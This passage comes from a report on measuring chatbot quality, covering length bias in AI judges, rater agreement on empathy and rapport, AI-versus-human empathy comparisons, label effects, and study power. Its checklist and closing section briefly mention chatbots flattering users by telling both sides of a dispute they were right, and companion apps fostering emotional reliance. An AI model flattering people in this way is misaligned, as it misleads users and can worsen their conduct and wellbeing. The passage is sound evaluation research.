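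An easier alternative is to look only at pairs of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this when AI judges compared two medical chatbots. For answers within 20% of each other in length, the win rates from the two judges were 56.9% and 48.1%, compared with 58.8% and 52.8% for all answers. The change was bigger when the researchers compared other models with the versions they were built from, with one model's win rate falling from 75.3% to 59.5%. However, only 6 to 50 questions in each of those comparisons had answers of similar length. Those questions may also have been unusual, such as simple ones that every model answers briefly, so this check can suggest a length bias but can't confirm it or rule it out.

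### Checks before reporting a result

The first three checks can use votes the team already has, if it recorded the order and text of the replies. The others need new ratings or new replies.

- **Order:** Calculate the win rate separately for each position, and confirm that each chatbot came first about half the time.
- **Similar lengths:** Report the win rate for pairs within 20% of each other in length, and how many pairs there were.
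- **Style adjustment:** Publish the adjusted and unadjusted scores together. If they put different chatbots first, run the experiment with padded and condensed replies.
- **Examples:** Change the score on the example reply for half of the raters in the pilot.
- **Confident errors:** Plant false facts in confident and cautious replies, and report how many raters catch in each.
- **Flattery:** Give each chatbot both sides of the same disputes, and count how often it tells both people that they were right.

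## Judging empathy and social skill

Researchers cannot add a known amount of empathy to a reply the way they can add padding or a false fact. People also use the term in several senses, so two studies that both report an "empathy score" may have measured different things.

### Four meanings of an empathy score

In reply B, the chatbot called the job-seeker's sleepless night miserable and "very common", and asked whether they wanted to talk about what worried them. An empathy score for that reply could mean any of these:

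| What the score describes | How to find out | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that follows a guideline | Raters look for listed acts, such as naming a feeling or asking a question | It does both |
| A reader's impression | Someone who reads the exchange rates how caring the reply sounds | Perhaps 4 out of 5 |
| The recipient's feeling of being understood | The job-seeker rates the reply | Perhaps 2, if "it's very common" came across as a brush-off |
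| A trait of the chatbot | No rating of a single reply can show this | Unknown |

Ratings can measure at most the first three. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked readers whether the writer of some relationship advice "seems to experience similar emotions" to the person receiving it. Advice from people averaged about 3.4 on a 5-point scale, and advice from GPT-4 averaged about 3.3. These scores measure how the texts came across to readers and are not evidence that GPT-4 felt anything.

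"Trait" can also mean, more modestly, a steady tendency to respond well. Testing for that would require ratings from many recipients, in different moods and over weeks, but most studies use a single reply or a short exchange.

### What experts agree on

Experts agree fairly well when rating supportive conversations, but much better on some questions than on others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own framework, or set of questions, for a total of 21 questions. The researchers also had crowdworkers' answers to the same questions.

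The median weighted kappa, with quadratic weights, was 0.58 between experts. Between the crowd and the experts' median rating it was 0.33. These are some of the individual questions:

| Question about the supporter's reply | Between experts | Crowd against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Does it try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
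| Does it shift the focus to the supporter? | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Does it paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed most about acts that a reader can point to in the text, such as giving advice or asking a question. They agreed least about whether a reply communicated understanding, which requires guessing what one person meant and how the other took it. With about 50 conversations per question, a difference of 0.1 means little. But the questions that scored 0.76 and 0.29 come from the same framework, and the same experts answered both about the same conversations, so most of that gap must come from the questions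 themselves.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it turns a personal trouble into something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each read it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding or dismissing emotions. The crowdworkers for one collection had an hour of training, but on the simple question of whether a reply explored the person's feelings, they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

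For six questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had described their problems. The crowd's ratings matched these better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11, so the crowd was not necessarily wrong. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers and recipients both rate generously. This is plausible, because weighted kappa counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently harsher than another. A correlation doesn't, so calculating one would help settle the question.

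If the match is real, the experts' scores reflect the wording well but are a poor guide to how recipients feel. A company therefore needs the experts if it wants to train its chatbot to stop giving unwanted advice, but it should ask users whether they feel understood.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median rating about as well as individual experts agreed with each other (a median kappa of 0.60), though this comparison slightly favours the model. Its kappa was only 0.17 on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, and dismissing emotions is probably the fault a team would most want to catch.

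### Rapport, humanness and the halo effect

Rapport, the sense that two speakers get on, is even harder to judge from a transcript. Müller and colleagues collected 1,053 sets of ratings for 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Each rater read nine conversations and scored each on 18 qualities from 1 to 5, from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation.

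The table gives the reliability of one rating and of the average of about five ratings. The last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how many raters are needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80. This number is 4 × (1 − *r*) / *r*, rounded up, where *r* is the reliability of one rating.

| Quality | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
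| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 23 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 30 |

Almost no study can afford thirty raters per conversation, but both speakers in these conversations were people, so raters had very little real variation in humanness to detect. A set that mixed clumsy chatbots with good ones would probably need fewer raters, so a team would benefit from running its own pilot before budgeting for 30.

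The study also reports a one-way ICC of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. The zeros more likely come from a failure in fitting the one-way model than from differences in rater severity, which is Müller and colleagues' explanation. Severity doesn't explain them because the formula behind the table's first column also counts it as noise, and the two methods should give similar results when researchers assign raters at random. Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts severity as disagreement, was 0.28 for accuracy, close to the 0.30 in the table.

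A bigger problem is that the raters didn't treat the 18 qualities as separate. Thirteen of the qualities fell into three groups, and the ratings within each group were closely correlated. One group contained accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency. Another contained satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy something. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression determines the ratings of supposedly separate qualities.

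The halo effect makes the better reliability figures harder to interpret. A rater reading a chat about films can't check whether the person who got the recommendation would have enjoyed it, so they may well score accuracy by how well the conversation seemed to go. The 0.30 for accuracy would then measure how far raters agree on that general impression.

Rapport, humanness, novelty, explainability and the adequacy of the interaction didn't belong to any of the three groups. Raters may have judged these qualities separately, but noise also weakens correlations. If the noise in two averages is unrelated, their correlation can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For humanness and accuracy that limit is √(0.41 × 0.69) = 0.53, even if the underlying qualities were identical. Noise can't be the whole reason, because the averages for novelty and user control were equally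 reliable (0.59) and only user control belonged to a group.

Even experts' answers to separate questions about empathy can overlap heavily. One framework that Kumar and colleagues tested has nine questions, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, an expert's other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation, so reporting those eight as separate findings mostly repeats the same finding.

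Müller and colleagues recommend asking about fewer qualities. A team that needs several can measure the halo effect by having a different group of raters judge each quality. If one group tends to call the same replies accurate that another group calls warm, the two qualities go together in the replies themselves. If the correlation is well below the one found when the same raters judge both qualities, even after allowing for noise, the halo effect accounts for the difference.

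### Why some studies report much higher agreement

Two studies from 2026 found far better agreement on emotional matters. *HEART* (2026) is a benchmark built from 300 conversations between a distressed person and a supporter. People and AI models each wrote the supporter's next message, in one to three sentences. Raters compared two of these messages and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically. Pairs of raters agreed 79.5% of the time, even though they received no guidelines. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.673.

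The paper's methods section rules out ties, but its results include them in 17.4% of the comparisons between people and models. The agreement figures suggest that raters could call a tie. With only two options, 79.5% agreement would give a kappa of at most (0.795 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.59. With 17.4% ties and the other votes split evenly, chance agreement is about 37% and kappa is 0.67.

The other study, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), coded 114 conversations that users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika had donated. The codes mark any visible harm and signs of emotional reliance in what users write, such as "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore". They don't measure the chatbot's empathy. The researchers could calculate Krippendorff's alpha for 36 of their 49 codes. The median was 0.76, and 34 of the 36 reached at least 0.60.

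(The same paper gives a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which can't be ordinary percentage agreement. On a yes-or-no code, raters who agree that often can't have an alpha above about 0.53. The researchers may have left out turns that nobody marked.)

Several things could explain the contrast with the film conversations. The comparison format alone doesn't guarantee higher agreement, because raters who compared booking dialogues in the study described earlier had a kappa of only 0.19. Training isn't necessary for higher agreement, since the *HEART* raters had none.

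A more convincing explanation for the result in *HEART* is that its replies differed widely in quality. According to its AI judges, the best model won 86% of its comparisons and the supporters' original messages won 11%, so many of the pairs must have been easy to judge. The AI judges matched the human raters 79% of the time overall, but only 61% of the time in pairs where the humans had no clear consensus. Raters also made one overall choice between two short messages, whereas the film raters had to distinguish 18 qualities.

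Coders probably agreed on the companionship codes because the codes describe visible acts and the coders had practiced. This fits what Kumar and colleagues found about advice and questions. Five of the researchers did the coding, after trying the codebook on five conversations in two rounds and discussing their disagreements after each round. But they belonged to the team that wrote the codes, and outsiders might agree less, as crowdworkers did with the researchers' guidelines described earlier. Some codes were also very rare. The code for compulsively returning to the chatbot had only one confirmed instance, so its alpha of 0.53 gives almost no information about agreement.

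A team can expect high agreement between raters if its systems differ widely or if it asks about acts that are visible in the text. It should expect much less agreement if it asks which of two polished assistants is warmer.

### AI replies against people's

In many studies, readers rate AI replies as more empathic than people's. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such comparisons in patient care. AI replies scored higher in 13 of 15 studies, according to AusDoc's *We’ve built a system where AI provides the empathy and doctors play the bots*, which also notes that all the replies were written. The comparisons may therefore underrate doctors who are kind in person but write curt messages.

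The best-known comparison, from 2023, used medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Health professionals preferred the AI's answer to a doctor's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. However, the AI's answers were significantly longer, and the doctors were answering strangers on a forum, presumably in a hurry.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, used stronger human comparison groups. They wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and had GPT-4 reply to each. In two experiments, the human replies came from the five crowdworkers, out of ten, whom members of the research group judged most compassionate. In two others, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Outside readers rated how well each reply reflected the person's emotional state, how compassionate it was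 and how impersonal it was, with the last item reverse-scored.

GPT-4 scored higher every time. When readers didn't know who wrote each reply, it scored 0.83 points higher than the crisis-line volunteers on a 5-point scale, and readers preferred its reply 74% of the time. Its lead was larger for replies about bad experiences than for replies about good ones.

These findings are solid for those replies but are weaker evidence about crisis workers in general, because only five people wrote the human replies, however many readers took part. The volunteers had also trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and timing matter, but here they had to write a single message to a fictional person.

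The instructions given to models and human writers can also favour one side. In *HEART*, human raters chose the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%. The models were told to acknowledge feelings, while the people's instructions emphasised a natural, speech-like tone and advice that respected boundaries. Raters were looking for empathy, so the models' instructions were more useful. Researchers at Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second, also worked on the study, although raters didn't know who had written each message.

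Models may do well partly because they repeat a formula that works. *HEART* reports that the AI messages followed a consistent template and relied heavily on reassurance, while people varied their approach more. The title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes the same combination. A rater who reads only one reply can't notice the template that a daily user of the chatbot will soon recognize.

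### What an AI label changes

Telling readers which replies came from an AI usually shrinks the AI's lead over human replies. The table shows how much higher AI replies scored than human replies, first with the source hidden and then with it correctly labeled. The first three rows use 5-point scales and the others 7-point scales. The figures from Festor and colleagues are for overall quality, and the rest are for compassion or empathy. The last three rows come from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026).

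| Study | Who rated | Who wrote the human replies | Source hidden | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 2 | Outside readers | Five selected crowdworkers | +0.65 | +0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 3 | Outside readers | Five crisis-line volunteers | +0.83 | +0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 1 | Outside readers | People whose advice sounded most human | +0.48 | +0.27 |
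| Wenger and colleagues, study 2 | People imagining the situation was theirs | Five undergraduate research assistants | – | +0.83 |
| Wenger and colleagues, study 3 | People imagining the situation was theirs | The selected crowdworkers and crisis-line volunteers from the first two rows | – | +0.18 |
| Wenger and colleagues, study 4 | People who had described their own situation | Strangers on Prolific | – | +0.26 |

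True labels roughly halved the AI's lead in the first three rows. Who wrote the human replies seems to matter at least as much. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, the AI led research assistants by 0.83 points and the selected writers by 0.18, though the situations and the AI's replies also changed.

To isolate the label's effect, Rubin, Perry and colleagues put different labels on the same AI-written messages in nine studies with over 6,000 participants (summarised in Hebrew University Psychology Department, 2025). People rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), the paper on these studies, also reports that merely suspecting a human writer of using AI lowered the ratings.

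Believing that AI helped write a reply may lower its perceived empathy about as much as believing that AI wrote all of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelling advice "AI" rather than "human" lowered readers' empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, and labelling it "human + AI" lowered them by 0.26.

Festor and colleagues, who also swapped labels, found weaker effects. In their first experiment, no label effect met their strict 1% threshold for significance. But they had excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to remember the label, or its absence. Random assignment should have put about 310 people in each of the three groups, but the final groups had 268, 218 and 155. People who remember a label may differ from those who don't, so these groups may no longer be comparable. In the second experiment, they repeated the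 label on every page, next to an icon. Calling advice AI-generated then lowered its ratings for overall quality by 0.31 points and for emotional empathy by 0.33, whoever had written it.

Labelling a response as human or AI does not change its text, so any effect on ratings must come from what the reader believes about its source. Blind ratings are therefore suited to judging which text reads better, but truthful labels are more useful for predicting how users will feel, because most people who use a chatbot know that it is one. When a team compares two versions of the same assistant, both have the same label, so labelling matters much less.

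### Rating one source higher and choosing the other

Even labelled ratings don't predict which source people will choose. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, then showed them a real reply from the source they chose. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard.

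Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so the ratings don't fairly compare chatbots with people. Someone may turn to a chatbot about a problem at work and to a person about a bereavement, and the work problem may be easier to answer well. Participants' choices of source don't have this weakness, and they are closer to what a company needs to know before it offers a chatbot as an alternative to a person.

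Participants also rated the AI as putting more effort into its replies than the human writers did, by 0.78 points on a 5-point scale in the second study. A model doesn't try harder in any ordinary sense, and participants couldn't see how long the human writers had spent, so they must have inferred effort from the text, as they infer much of what goes into an empathy rating.

### Questionnaires for perceived empathy

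Recipients can report whether they felt understood, but a single question measures this unreliably. Festor and colleagues used one question for each kind of empathy and acknowledge that this probably added measurement error. Several questions work better if they all measure the same thing and the recipients themselves answer them.

In their last three studies, Wenger and colleagues used six statements, which participants rated for agreement:

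| Judgement of the reply | Feeling of the recipient |
|---|---|
| The response was empathetic | Reading it makes me feel comforted |
| The response was compassionate | Reading it makes me feel cared for |
| The response was caring | Reading it makes me feel validated |

The split matches the difference between an impression of the text and the recipient's own feeling. The researchers checked it with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether two hidden qualities can explain the correlations among the six answers. The two-quality model fitted well, and both sets of three answers were highly consistent, with reliabilities from 0.88 to 0.96.

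The scores for empathy and feeling heard hardly differed. The AI's lead was 0.83 for empathy and 0.84 for feeling heard in the second study, 0.18 and 0.21 in the third, and 0.26 for both in the fourth. People who find a reply caring may also feel cared for. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, since each participant answered all six questions in a row about a reply of a few sentences. The exploratory questions on authenticity and connection to the responder were more informative, because the AI had no reliable lead over high-quality human replies on either.

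In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues used a longer questionnaire with three statements each on understanding, validation and caring. Many of the statements describe acts, such as paraphrasing the experience or asking more about it. The AI's replies scored higher than those of crisis-line volunteers by 0.24 points on understanding, 0.30 on validation and 0.55 on caring. A developer can learn more from these separate scores than from one overall score. But outside readers filled in the questionnaire, so it measures their impression of the replies.

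In the CARE measure, an older questionnaire from medicine, patients score a consultation on ten points, such as whether the doctor really listened. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, published in 2024, has ten items written for interactive systems. Either is a better starting point than a question invented for one study, provided the person who had the conversation answers it. A questionnaire that works for patients may not work for strangers reading a transcript.

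### Do ratings predict later wellbeing?

There is some evidence that measures of a human therapist's empathy predict how well clients do. Elliott and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, which *HEART* cites, found a correlation of 0.28 between the two. This is useful but modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Part of the correlation could also arise because clients who are getting better may think more highly of their therapist.

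The evidence for chatbots is much more limited. Wenger and colleagues write that people "benefit from AI empathy when they experience it", but they measured only how people felt immediately after reading a reply. *HEART* more carefully describes its scores as perceived empathy and calls for studies that follow people's wellbeing over time.

Higher ratings may not always go with better outcomes. In the flattery experiments described earlier, people gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. Conversations alone aren't enough to measure outcomes either. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of emotional reliance in 63.2% of the companion-app conversations and visible harm in 10.5%, but a transcript contains only what the user chose to mention, and someone who stopped seeing friends might never write about it.

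A direct test would collect ratings after a conversation and measure wellbeing some weeks later. Unreliable ratings make such a study much larger. For 80% power, the number of people needed is roughly

people = (2.8 / correlation)²

Suppose that perfectly measured rapport had a correlation of 0.28 with later wellbeing. The study would need 100 people. Noise in the ratings shrinks the observed correlation by the square root of their reliability, so the number of people has to be divided by the reliability itself:

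| Rapport ratings for each conversation | Reliability | Correlation the study would see | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 1.00 | 0.28 | 100 |
| 23 outside raters | 0.80 | 0.25 | 125 |
| One outside rater | 0.15 | 0.11 | About 670 |

With one rater per conversation, a study of 100 people would probably find no link between rapport and wellbeing, and its researchers might wrongly conclude that none exists. Adding raters costs far less than following hundreds more people for weeks. Asking the participants themselves costs even less and measures their feeling of rapport more directly, but their mood that day could affect both the rating and the wellbeing score. The researchers could adjust for part of this by also measuring wellbeing before the conversation.
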